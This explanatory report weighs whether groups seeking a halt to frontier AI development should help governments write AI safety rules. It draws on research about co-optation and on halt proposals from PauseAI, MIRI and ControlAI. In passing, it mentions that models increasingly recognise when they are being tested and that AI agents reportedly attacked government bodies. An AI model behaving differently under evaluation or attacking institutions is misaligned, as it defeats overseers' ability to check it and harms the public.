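# When opponents of a technology help design its safety rules

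## What is the choice, and who faces it?

Some campaign groups want to stop the development of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments and AI companies are writing safety rules for that AI, and they invite outsiders to comment on drafts, help with the wording or endorse the result. A group that accepts may get a stricter rule, but it may also help persuade the public that the technology is in good hands, when the group believes the opposite. A group that declines avoids that risk but leaves the rule to people who want the technology built.

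A British case shows how the choice can arise. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), announced that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, would publish details of new international standards "for discussion". Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI built around four guardrails: people can tell when AI goes wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check on developers, and the public can be confident that AI does good. None of the four would stop anyone from training a stronger model. Suppose the Institute asks a group that wants to stop such training how many hours a developer should have to report an incident. Answering "twenty-four" would be useful, but the group would be advising an industry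 on how to do work that the group thinks it should not do at all.

In this report, *frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A *halt* is a stop to developing a technology or a defined class of it, either temporary (a pause or moratorium) or permanent (a ban). A *halt advocate* is a person or group whose stated aim is a halt. A *conditional halt* is a rule that forbids developers to go further until they meet a stated safety condition. A *safety framework* is an AI company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

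A safety framework can contain a conditional halt. In its framework of September 2023, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, promised to pause scaling its models whenever its safety procedures could not keep up. According to the campaign website *Do not accept*, it dropped the promise in 2026, arguing that a pause made no sense if rivals kept racing.

### From a comment to a promise of silence

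The least demanding way to take part is to submit a written comment to a public consultation. This takes a group a few days, commits it to nothing and puts its objection on the record. The convenor (the government or company that runs the process) gets some free expertise and can report that it consulted its critics, even if it changes nothing. But one submission among hundreds adds little to a rule's credibility.

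A group that joins a panel sees drafts early and can question officials and companies directly. In exchange, the group's name may appear on the panel's report, and confidentiality rules may keep its member from saying publicly what went wrong in meetings. As long as the member stays, the convenor can also say that the panel includes a critic.

Co-drafting lets a group influence a rule's wording, for instance whether a developer "must" or "should" stop a dangerous test. It also makes the group a part-author of the rule, so attacking it later is awkward. Halt advocates sometimes draft rules uninvited. The campaign group ControlAI wrote a full bill with the help of parliamentary lawyers and presented it to the prime minister's office, according to ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*. A group that drafts uninvited chooses the subject itself and does not become a co-author of the government's own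 plans.

A group that endorses a rule puts its name to the finished text, ideally in return for a stronger clause. The endorsement is valuable to the convenor, which cannot itself supply a known opponent's word that the rule is sound. Most people will never read the rule, but they may well notice who endorsed it.

Agreeing not to oppose is probably the heaviest commitment of the five, because the group gives up its campaign for as long as the deal lasts, including protests, rival bills and hostile briefings. It can look like less than an endorsement, since the group says nothing. A group should want large concessions in return, but its supporters will struggle to judge whether it got them because they see only that it has gone quiet.

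How much a group can achieve in any of these roles depends on who makes the final decision. In the classic account, *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens gain. On the fourth rung, consultation, officials hold surveys, neighbourhood meetings and public inquiries. Arnstein thought these were window dressing, according to Coventry City Council's summary. On the fifth, placation, citizens sit on committees and advise, but the powerholders keep the right to decide. Real bargaining begins on the sixth rung, partnership. On the top two, citizens hold most of the seats or run the programme themselves.

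A comment on an AI rule belongs on the fourth rung and most panel seats on the fifth. Co-drafting reaches the sixth only if the convenor cannot rewrite the text alone afterwards. The ladder fits halt advocates imperfectly, though. Arnstein wrote about poor citizens who wanted a share in running public programmes. A halt advocate wants the programme not to run, and even a majority on a committee is no help if the committee has no authority to say stop. So a group has to look at the remit as well as the seats. (Sociologists have a name for the process by which a seat without power wears an opponent down, *co-optation*.)

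### Who wants a halt, and of what

The demand with the widest support is for a ban on developing *superintelligence*, which the *Statement on Superintelligence* defines as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the statement in October 2025, and more than 71,000 people have signed it. They want the ban to stay in force until the public strongly supports the work and scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably". Early signers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the conservative strategist Steve Bannon, as Bloomberg reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

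This is a conditional halt in its plainest form. It leaves open who would certify the scientific consensus or measure the public support, but it does settle the burden of proof, since development stays forbidden until somebody shows that it is safe. The Existential Risk Observatory, another nonprofit, has proposed a treaty under which development would instead continue until government safety institutes judge the risk unacceptable, and then pause. That treaty would depend heavily on the quality of the institutes' tests, so a halt advocate would have strong reasons to help design them.

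*The Direct Institutional Plan*, published by ControlAI, asks each country to ban the deliberate development of superintelligence, prohibit precursors such as AI that automates AI research or hacking, and license advanced AI development. Companies would have to demonstrate that a system will not use forbidden capabilities before they run it. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), urged governments not to wait for another warning shot. ControlAI also asks British parliamentarians to support a statement calling for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", and over 100 of them have. That statement does not mention a ban, so many people who don't want a halt could sign it.

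PauseAI, a campaign group that organises volunteers and street protests, sets a much lower threshold. PauseAI (2024) asked for a treaty to stop the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, "until we know how to build them safely" and can keep them under democratic control. A system would count as more powerful if it had more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, or arithmetic steps) in training, or had capabilities likely to exceed GPT-4's. An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve large training runs and deployments. The pause would be permanent if safety turned out to be unachievable. A later version, PauseAI (2025), no longer names GPT-4 in its headline demand, which instead refers to "the most powerful general AI systems".

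The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, proposes the strictest limits. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft agreement between the United States and China, which other countries would later join. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of PauseAI's limit, and require monitoring of those above 10²². Owners would have to move any computing cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly $500,000 of hardware at 2025 prices, into facilities open to inspection. By MIRI's count, developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, so the cap would stop them from training new frontier models the way they do now.

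MIRI does not expect governments to go straight to this. It suggests starting with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, followed by voluntary commitments and disclosures, and then binding limits. The institute has long faced the question of how far to welcome such half-measures. In March 2023 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that a proposed six-month pause would be better than none, but that he had not signed the letter calling for it because it asked for too little.

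These differences in aim affect how much taking part conflicts with a group's goals. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute want to ban superintelligence. They can support a rule on incident reports without endorsing superintelligence, because nobody has to build it to follow the rule. The conflict is sharper for PauseAI and MIRI because they want to stop the training of new frontier models, which is the activity that a rule on safe training would govern.

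Advocates of a halt may still be unable to keep out of rule-writing altogether. PauseAI's proposed agency would need standards for approving a training run, and MIRI's treaty would set up a technical body to revise its thresholds. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from US members of Congress Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, ties a halt to rule-writing most closely. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has clear rules and a review process in place. Halt advocates who helped finish those rules would bring the end of the pause closer, but if they stayed away, development might restart anyway under laxer rules.

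Many critics of the AI industry do not advocate a halt. Axios reported in *First look* (2026) that Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, want development to stretch over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", with more transparency from the companies. They want to delay superintelligence and use the time to prepare for it. Human rights organisations have other concerns. The Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) pressed the British government on discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy. For groups like these, a good safety rule is the goal, or a large part of it, so an invitation to help write one poses no special problem.

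### Why 2026

The choice became pressing because, within about three months, politicians took up the idea of a ban and governments began offering an alternative. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence in Britain. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, urged Burnham to back it, but the government said the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Sanders and Casar unveiled their American bill on 23 September (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

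Pressure to legislate grew after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in protest and after reports that AI agents had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. But Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). The AI Security Institute then warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham responded with the plan for standards. His office said he had consulted, or would soon consult, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but it named no campaign group. Halt advocates therefore have to decide how hard to push for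 a place in the discussion and what to do if they get one.

### Signing for a ban and for safeguards at once

Halt groups already endorse ordinary safeguards. The clearest example is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute and a broad coalition published in March. One of its 33 principles would prohibit superintelligence on nearly the same terms as the Statement of October 2025. The others include off-switches for powerful systems, testing of chatbots for harms such as increased suicidal thoughts, labels on AI-generated content, independent safety standards and legal liability for developers. A poll of 1,004 likely US voters on the Declaration's website found that 69% supported prohibiting superintelligence until someone proves it safe and 73% supported protecting children from manipulative AI. If those figures are right, the ban was almost as popular as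 the most popular safeguard.

The Statement's prohibition requires consensus that superintelligence *will* be developed safely, while the Declaration's requires consensus only that it *can* be. The Declaration's condition is easier to meet, because scientists could agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that the companies racing to build superintelligence would use it.

Its 908 individual signers include Bannon, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft. They agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), and the list doesn't show whether a signer cares about the ban or the labels. To make its position clear, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, attached a statement that backed the spirit of the principles, set out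 demands for workers, and warned against conceding "to the notion that AI adoption is inevitable".

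## How can taking part defeat an opponent's own aim?

Some opponents turn down an invitation because they dislike the other people involved. The more serious refusers expect to get less of what they want by accepting than by staying outside. Sociologists have tried to work out when they are right, and the classic study concerns dams and fertiliser.

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, sell electricity and improve farming in a poor region of the American South. Its leaders often said they worked through the "grass roots". The sociologist Philip Selznick studied what that meant in practice and called it *co-optation*. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), quoted in Betz's *Philip Selznick* (1964), he defined co-optation as bringing new people into an organisation's leadership or policy-making "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence".

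The definition leaves open who gains more, and in the Tennessee Valley that depended on how strong the newcomers were. The region's agricultural colleges and their ally the Farm Bureau, a lobby for better-off farmers, could have done the TVA serious political damage. The TVA quietly let them run much of its farm programme and changed its own policies to suit them, an arrangement Selznick called informal co-optation. Ordinary farmers were publicly given local committees, which helped carry out the TVA's programmes and shared responsibility for the results but had little say in what the programmes were. Selznick called this formal co-optation.

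A campaign group should be a little suspicious of an invitation that the convenor announces in a press release, because a convenor that has to give way to a strong opponent may well prefer to do it quietly. The group can also ask whether it could hurt the convenor by staying away. If it couldn't, it is probably in the same position as the farmers' committees.

When critics of official panels talk about co-optation, they usually mean only the kind that happens through committees. This kind can happen without anyone planning it. In Selznick's theory, as Betz explains it, control and consent are inseparable because leaders cannot run an organisation for long without winning support for what they do. An official may sincerely want the critics' help, but the main result may be that they stop objecting.

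### How often a group gets a seat and nothing else

The sociologist William Gamson put numbers on the problem in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). He took a sample of 53 "challenging groups" that were active in the United States between 1800 and 1945 and measured the success of each in two ways. *Acceptance* meant that the group's opponents came to treat it as a legitimate spokesman, by consulting it, negotiating with it, formally recognising it or giving its members positions. *New advantages* meant that the people it spoke for got things the group had asked for. The two measures give four outcomes:

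| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | Full response: 20 groups | Co-optation: 5 groups |
| **Not accepted** | Pre-emption: 6 groups | Collapse: 22 groups |

Co-optation, in which a group was accepted but won no new advantages, was the rarest outcome. Of the 25 groups that were accepted, 20 also won new advantages, compared with six of the other 28. This is evidence against the view that accepted groups are usually co-opted, but it doesn't prove that acceptance produces gains. A group strong enough to gain acceptance was probably strong enough to win something without it.

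Two features of the data should still worry advocates of a halt. First, sixteen of the groups wanted to displace their opponents altogether, and only one of those sixteen won new advantages. A halt falls short of displacement, since an AI company could survive a ban on superintelligence by selling the models it already has, but it is much closer to displacement than an eight-hour working day is. Second, Gamson's measure counts what a group gained but not what it gave up in return. Suppose a group that wanted to stop the training of frontier models accepts a rule on incident reports and then fades away. Gamson's measure could classify that outcome as a "full response" even though the group's founders would call it a defeat.

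### An agenda that admits "how" but not "whether"

Opponents who refuse to take part most often object to the agenda. The organizer sets the scope of the discussion before inviting anyone, and those who attend accept that scope by coming. They then can't argue against the whole activity, so they spend their time proposing improvements. They end up helping to write a text based on the assumption that the activity will continue.

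In *Desafios ativistas à democracia deliberativa* (2014), the Portuguese translation of her 2001 essay *Activist Challenges to Deliberative Democracy*, the American political theorist Iris Marion Young explains why a reasonable person might decline to take part on these grounds. She imagines an argument between an activist and a "deliberative democrat", who holds that opponents should reason together until they find a policy all can accept. Her main example is a county welfare council, planned after a 1996 federal law ended the entitlement to public assistance in the United States. The county welfare department wants to do its best for its clients, so it plans to give the council real influence over how the county applies the law, and it asks a local anti-poverty group to send representatives.

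The group debates for some weeks and declines to take part. The council will be able to decide where welfare offices go and how to administer help with childcare, but it cannot add offices and has no say over who qualifies for the help or how much money there is. The activists conclude that no humane policy is possible within those limits, so they instead pressure the state legislature, for example by occupying the state's department of social services. They object to the premises of the council's discussions rather than to how it would conduct them.

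Young does not think this makes them fanatics. She considers a person reasonable if they have considered a range of alternatives, chosen between them with some thought, and are able and willing to justify the choice to others. The activists did all of that. Some of the activist's other complaints in her essay are easier to answer. If officials meet in secret or poor people cannot get to the hearings, the deliberative democrat can propose opening the meetings to the public and paying for childcare. But Young finds no adequate answer to the complaint about the agenda inside official processes. She would like separate forums, mostly outside official policy discussion and even opposed to it, where people can examine the basic arrangements themselves.

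The welfare case applies fairly well to AI. A panel on incident reporting can choose between a 24-hour and a 72-hour deadline, but it cannot decide that nobody should train the model. Like the anti-poverty group, British halt advocates have another route, through Parliament, where a bill to prohibit superintelligence already exists. The comparison is weaker on justice. Young's activists refuse because they think the limits on the council are unjust, but a minister who thinks AI development is legitimate will see nothing unjust in a panel that takes it as given. Her argument shows that a halt advocate can reasonably refuse to take part, but it is less useful to someone who is unsure whether development should stop.

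Taking part for a long time may also limit what opponents can imagine. Young's activist worries that participants absorb the shared assumptions of a debate and let them shape the agreement they reach. She points to international talks on greenhouse gases, where governments argued fiercely about how to divide the cuts but assumed that a developed economy must burn a lot of fossil fuel. Similarly, an AI campaigner who spends a year working on reporting thresholds could come to think that serious people don't propose a halt to AI development.

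Levinson (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and Justice*, thinks that Young makes the two characters too pure. She cites a newspaper report on a protest against the drug industry by ACT UP, the AIDS campaign group. Two veterans of the group came to the "die-in" in jackets and ties because they had a meeting afterwards at the office of the US trade representative. People can therefore protest and meet officials on the same day. But these protesters wanted the United States to stop obstructing cheap AIDS drugs abroad, and trade officials had some power over that, so the meeting could address whether the obstruction should continue. Young wanted democrats to value both activities, and doubted only that they could "usually occur together". Drake (2007), in *Group Difference and Institutional Accommodation*, regards this difficulty as a serious gap in the theory of deliberation.

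### What outsiders conclude from a name on a list

Voters who see a well-known critic's name on an AI standard will assume that she would have stayed away from a sham. They will worry less, and the politicians who answer to them will feel less pressure to do more. Even if the critic spoke against the text at every meeting, voters who know only that she took part will still be reassured.

A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 50% chance that a set of rules is adequate. She believes that a certain campaign group would join 80% of sound processes and 20% of unsound ones. When she learns that the group has joined, she should raise her estimate to 80%. Now suppose that the group in fact accepts every invitation it gets. Its presence then carries no information, and her estimate should have stayed at 50%. The other 30 points are legitimacy that the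 group has lent without meaning to. It could take them back by announcing beforehand that it goes to everything and that its attendance means nothing, but few groups like to describe themselves that way, and the convenor writes the press release. (Whether a weak rule lowers support for a strong one even without a critic's name on it is a separate question, which experimenters have studied.)

Attending a meeting can lend it legitimacy even when the guests get almost no chance to speak. The day before the World Trade Organization met in Seattle in 1999, its officials hastily arranged a meeting for campaign groups. Many activists saw this as an attempt to buy off the opposition and demonstrated outside. Some who went in were also disappointed. According to Young, the agenda was already fixed, and they listened to the organisation's director and other powerful figures but had very little time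 to question them.

A good reply to this part of the refusers' case is that a critic's name helps a convenor only while the public believes the critic is independent. Holdo and Bengtsson, in *Non-Cooptation as Strategy*, define co-opting as getting contenders to work with you without giving them any new advantages. They say the contenders then stop looking credible, lose their legitimacy and become irrelevant. Their endorsement would then be no use to a convenor that wants lasting support. In *Power Games*, Holdo argues that even elites who care only about keeping power will often do better not to co-opt. He described such a case in an earlier study, *Reasons of Power* (2016), about the Argentine city of Rosario, where residents helped to decide how the city spent part of its budget. City officials needed residents who were visibly independent to make the programme look legitimate.

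How well the reply applies to AI depends on how long the convenor needs the critic. Rosario's officials had to deal with the same residents again in the next budget. But a government that wants a week of good coverage for a new standard can use a group until it loses its credibility, then find another group next time.

### Money, access and the working week

Once a group has joined, its staff have something to lose. Officials take their calls, and journalists contact them because they know what is going on. Donors like to pay for visible influence, and some staff may hope to work in government one day. The convenor loses almost nothing by withdrawing this access, while the group would have to explain to its donors why it no longer gets into meetings. So even staff who haven't changed their minds about AI will hesitate to say anything that might end the arrangement.

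Opponents who take part can come to depend on the government for money. In 1968 the National Welfare Rights Organization, a movement of American welfare recipients, accepted a federal contract worth more than $400,000 to help monitor a work programme that it had opposed. The contract paid for staff and let the organisation see how the programme ran. But an organisation set up to fight the welfare authorities now drew part of its income from the federal government.

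Taking part also uses up time, which is a more ordinary problem and perhaps a worse one for small groups. If a group with six policy staff sends two of them to a working party for a year, it loses a third of its policy staff for that year. A large AI company can easily spare two people. Technical questions also lead to more technical questions. A rule on incident reports needs a definition of an incident, which means deciding whether a near miss counts. Each answer may improve the rule, so there is never an obvious moment to stop. Young's activist similarly complains that the welfare council would take up the energy of committed people and leave them little time to organise others against the limits themselves.

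Regulators become dependent too, which is the basis of the best argument for taking part. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite observed that a regulator and a company that deal with each other for years can save a lot of trouble by cooperating. The same familiarity lets the company *capture* the regulator, which starts to serve the industry it is supposed to police. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to add a public-interest group as a third party. The group would see all the information the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with the company, and have the same right to take the company to court. If the regulator became too lenient, the group could act in its place. They knew that companies might capture the group too, so they wanted rival groups to be able to compete for its position.

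By that standard, most invitations to comment on AI rules are poor. They offer a seat in the discussion, perhaps some of the information, and no power to enforce anything. A group that wants a halt could reasonably make the missing powers a condition of joining. Even with the seat, the information and the enforcement power, it would be filling a role that Ayres and Braithwaite designed for a group that wants the company to obey the law and continue its business. It would prevent capture of the regulator, which is useful, but that brings a halt no closer if the regulator cannot order one.

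### Supporters go home

People who march or write to their representatives do so partly because they think nobody in charge is listening. That reason weakens when their leaders get a seat on the panel writing the rules. The leaders may also ask for calm, since a protest outside the ministry would embarrass them inside it. After some months, volunteers have little to do and the mailing list goes quiet. The convenor had invited the group because it could make trouble. Once the convenor notices that the group no longer can, it has less reason to concede anything.

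Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward made this argument in *Poor People's Movements* (1977), a study of the American movements of unemployed and industrial workers in the 1930s and the later civil rights and welfare rights campaigns. In their view, poor people won concessions through disruption, such as strikes, sit-ins and riots. Officials responded by opening channels for grievances, which organisers took as a sign of their own influence. The organisers turned to building formal organisations and negotiating, and so gave up disruption, the one thing officials had feared. When the unrest died down, officials stopped listening and took back some of the concessions.

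Gamson's figures are some evidence against this argument, since the groups he studied did better on average when they had a formal organisation. The theory is also about people who could bargain only through disruption. Halt advocates can also draw on famous scientists, friendly legislators and opinion polls, which remain when a street campaign ends. The argument applies most to a street movement like PauseAI, and less to a research institute that never relied on mass protest.

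More direct evidence comes from rural China, where the political scientist Daniel Mattingly used case studies, an experiment and a national dataset to study what happens when local notables join formal political bodies. Their inclusion helped the state requisition land and enforce family planning, and it forestalled collective action, although one might expect notables to speak up for their neighbours. Mattingly thinks that cases from Scotland and the United States suggest a similar mechanism. But a campaign director in London has far less hold over supporters than a village leader has over kin, and supporters who disagree can join another group.

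Members who leave may also fight with those who stay. Maguwu and Dayley (2019) quote research by Nadine Sika, who interviewed Egyptian activists and found that co-optation set off struggles within movements, which fragmented them and made them easier to repress. A democratic government will not usually repress a divided movement, but a split can still do serious damage, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, found after it negotiated over a wiretapping law in the 1990s.

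### The order in which it happens

These effects build up slowly. In *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (2005), Patrick Coy and Timothy Hedeen followed community mediation in the United States over a quarter of a century. It began in the late 1970s as an alternative to courts that its founders considered expensive, slow and unresponsive to local needs. They wanted neighbourhood volunteers to help people settle their own disputes, and they cared about social justice and local control. Over the years, mediation increasingly became part of the court system it was meant to replace. Coy and Hedeen divide this process into four stages. Broadly, an institution adopts its challengers' language and methods before it absorbs their people, and the challengers' goals change last.

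Opponents can easily miss it when others borrow their language, because it feels like winning. Maguwu and Dayley give the example of businesses that adopted "sustainability" and "green" from environmentalists and weakened the words' meaning. Something similar could happen to "pause" if it came to mean any delay that a company chose for itself.

A halt group that joins a panel would probably accept the limits on the agenda first, because it couldn't join otherwise. Outsiders would draw their conclusions as soon as the convenor published the list of members. Over the following months, the work would take up staff time, the staff would grow used to their access, and supporters would drift away. By the time anyone asked whether to leave, the group would have fewer people to go back to. Leaving is therefore easiest at the start, when the group knows least about whether the process is any good.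 But Coy and Hedeen found varying degrees of co-optation and a series of individual decisions along the way, so a group that has taken the early steps doesn't have to take the rest.

### Telling co-optation from an ordinary compromise

A group that has struck a good bargain also goes quieter, as it should. Its behaviour alone therefore won't show whether taking part served or defeated its aim. To tell, one has to look at what the convenor gave up.

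The best evidence that a group has made a real compromise would be a change that the convenor or the industry had resisted before the talks, that burdens them, and that stays in force if the group leaves. Suppose a government plans to give developers 72 hours to report serious incidents, and a group that wants a halt gets this cut to 24. If the companies already report within a day, the group has gained nothing in return for its cooperation. If the final rule instead bars the release of a model until independent testers approve it, and a company has to postpone a launch as a result, the group has made a real compromise, even though it didn't get the halt it wanted.

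It is harder to show that the group's presence caused the change. Kolb, in *Protest and Opportunities*, points out that interest groups, public opinion, the media and political parties all influence a policy at the same time as a movement. Six of Gamson's groups won new advantages without any acceptance, so a group that stayed outside would still have won some concessions. One rough check is to compare the clauses the group worked on with those it left alone. If both became stricter by about the same amount, the pressure probably came from somewhere else.

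Timing also helps distinguish a bargain from co-optation. In a bargain, the opposition softens after the concession or together with it. If a group drops its public criticism in the first month and the first concession is still under discussion in the tenth, that looks like co-optation. But the members may instead have learned something by taking part and sincerely changed their minds about the danger. If so, they should be able to explain their reasons to colleagues who didn't take part, and persuade at least some of them.

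## Why would an opponent help write the rules, and does that make it complicit?

An opponent can understand all these dangers and still accept an invitation, usually for the sake of *harm reduction*, which means making an activity less dangerous while it continues, without approving of it. A nurse who hands out clean needles is not recommending heroin. Similarly, a campaigner can persuade a minister to shorten the deadline for reporting AI incidents without thinking that anyone should train the models.

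### The case for taking part

A halt may never come, or may come late. The British government turned down Sobel's bill the same autumn it offered to discuss standards, and MIRI's treaty requires both the United States and China to agree. Even if such campaigns eventually succeed, companies will release many models first, and criminals may use some of them to break into hospital networks. A group that works only for a ban does nothing about those harms unless it wins.

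A halt would also have to be enforced, and nobody can enforce a cap on training runs without knowing who owns the chips, where they are and how to measure a run. An ordinary safety law can supply much of this, for instance through a register of large data centres and inspectors with a right of entry. If ministers came to favour a halt after an accident, they could use the existing inspectorate instead of having to build one first, perhaps while public concern faded.

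Disclosure rules could help bring about that change of mind. Companies see most of their models' alarming behaviour first, and outsiders learn about it only if the company publishes it or an employee leaks it. A law that requires companies to publish test results and protects employees who speak up would give halt advocates evidence they can't gather themselves. Halt advocates also have a reason to help draft the law, because a company would probably prefer to define an "incident" as an event that injured someone, while they would press to include near misses.

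Finally, the panel will meet whether or not the opponents come. If no critic attends, officials will hear mostly from the AI companies. This argument is weaker if other critics are willing to go. A human rights group might argue just as well for strict reporting deadlines, so a halt group has to ask what it would add. It might, for example, be the only group there to ask what test result would make the government stop a training run.

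### What one halt advocate concluded

Michael Dickens makes several of these points in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*. He wants an international agreement that bans superintelligence until somebody proves it safe, so he has no obvious motive to exaggerate what lighter rules can do. He thinks they can do little directly about *misalignment*, the danger that an AI will pursue goals its makers did not intend. He sees more value in what they might make possible later, and he goes through eight kinds:

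| Rule | How it might help | Dickens's reservations |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on AI chips | Slower development abroad and less pressure to race | Other countries might build their own chip industries, though he doubts this would make matters worse |
| A safety standards body | Settles who would oversee companies and helps to target later rules | None given |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Show officials the danger; later laws could require a shutdown after a bad result | Models increasingly recognise tests, and testing a model doesn't make it safe |
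| Published safety frameworks | Outsiders can press companies to improve them | Most leading companies publish them already and will drop them when they become inconvenient |
| Advance notice of large training runs | Governments know what companies are training | He can't see what notice achieves alone, but thinks it does no harm |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Exposes dangerous conduct | Probably a small effect on the risk of extinction |
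| Incident reports | Show officials the danger | There may be no incident, or it may escape notice or come too late |
| Security against theft of models | Rivals and criminals can't simply copy a leading model | A rule strict enough to work would hardly be "weak" |

Dickens also lists four drawbacks of weak rules. Working on them takes time away from strong ones. Politicians may feel that they have dealt with the problem. Slower development delays the benefits of AI, though he thinks a lower risk of extinction easily justifies that. Finally, company leaders allege that a law might get in the way of better safeguards of their own, which he finds hard to believe. He is also unsure whether weak rules make strong ones more likely, because the research he found on politics and the psychology of small requests was inconclusive.

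He concludes that weak rules are good and is glad when people campaign for them, but he thinks strong rules are much better and would put his own extra effort into those. He calls his arguments far from definitive and has some sympathy for people who think weak rules matter more right now.

Dickens, however, is assessing the rules themselves, not whether to help officials write them. He thinks a group loses little by publicly supporting bills such as California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, because they were not competing with anything stronger. But drafting rules takes far longer than making a public statement, and he doesn't consider that a known critic's name may reassure voters. His analysis is therefore a better argument for publicly endorsing a bill than for spending a year helping to draft one.

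### How much would the safeguards have to achieve?

A small model can illustrate what a group would need to gain by joining to make up for a lower chance of a halt, though nobody has measured any of the quantities in it. Let *h* be the chance of a halt if the group stays out, *d* the drop in that chance if it joins, and *r* the share of the harm that the group's safeguards would remove if no halt came. Assume that a halt removes all the harm, and set the harm with neither a halt nor the group's safeguards to 1.

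If the group stays out, the expected harm is 1 − *h*. If it joins, the chance that no halt comes rises to 1 − *h* + *d*, but the safeguards leave only 1 − *r* of the harm. The expected harm is then (1 − *h* + *d*)(1 − *r*). Joining is better when

*r* > *d* / (1 − *h* + *d*)

Suppose that a halt has a 10% chance and that joining lowers it by two percentage points. The threshold is then 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2%, so the group's safeguards would have to bring a 50% chance of catastrophe down to about 48.9%. With a 50% chance of a halt and a drop of five points, the threshold is 0.05/0.55, or about 9.1%. It is higher partly because the drop is larger and partly because safeguards matter only if no halt comes, which is less likely when the chance of a halt is high.

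These thresholds look low, which favours taking part. Even if joining ended any chance of a halt, so that *d* equalled *h*, the threshold would rise only to *h*. A group that gives a halt a 10% chance should still join if it expects to remove more than 10% of the harm.

But *r* may be very small. It counts only what the group adds, which is little if officials would have written nearly the same rule without it. And if Dickens is right that weak rules do little about misalignment, *r* could be tiny for the danger that halt advocates fear most. If *r* is 0.5% and the chance of a halt is 10%, joining is worthwhile only if it lowers that chance by less than about 0.45 percentage points, and no campaigner can estimate a political effect that small.

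Joining might also raise the chance of a halt, which would make *d* negative. The threshold then falls below zero, so the group should join even if its safeguards achieve nothing. If joining raised the chance from 10% to 12%, it would be worthwhile even if the resulting rule made the remaining harm about 2% worse. The arguments about monitoring and disclosure are arguments that joining has this effect. So the two sides most need to settle whether *d* is positive or negative, and they can't do that with algebra.

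The formula leaves out several things. A halt might remove only part of the harm, which would lower the threshold proportionally, from 2.2% to 1.1% if the halt were half as effective. The formula also leaves out timing, although a halt would be useless if it came after somebody had built a dangerous superintelligence. It doesn't include the other campaigns the group's staff could have run, or any benefits of AI. It also treats harm the group helps to cause the same as harm it fails to prevent, which many people think is a mistake.

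### George and the weapons laboratory

In Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), the British philosopher Bernard Williams argued against utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best results. The University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"* reproduces one of his examples, about a chemist called George who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. George's health is poor, his wife has to work, and their small children are suffering from the strain. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will go to someone with no such scruples, who will push the research forward faster.

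A utilitarian would tell George to accept. *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (Pomona College, 2019) explains Williams's two objections to this reasoning. It makes George responsible for what other people do, and he can't reason this way and keep his integrity. Integrity here means roughly that a person's actions come from the commitments that matter most to them. George's opposition to these weapons is one of those commitments, and a utilitarian would have him set it aside whenever doing so led to a better overall outcome.

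The older chemist is making the argument about the empty seat, and Williams gives halt advocates a fair answer to it. If companies write a lax rule because no critic came, the critics are less to blame for it than the companies. But the critics may still have a good reason to prevent it, just as a passer-by has a good reason to stop a fight he didn't start.

But George would be doing the weapons research himself, and the world would benefit only because he worked more slowly than whoever would otherwise take the job. Someone who drafts a safety rule restricts other people's work, and she does more good the better she does her job. The closer parallel to George is a halt advocate who takes a job training frontier models because the next applicant would care less about safety.

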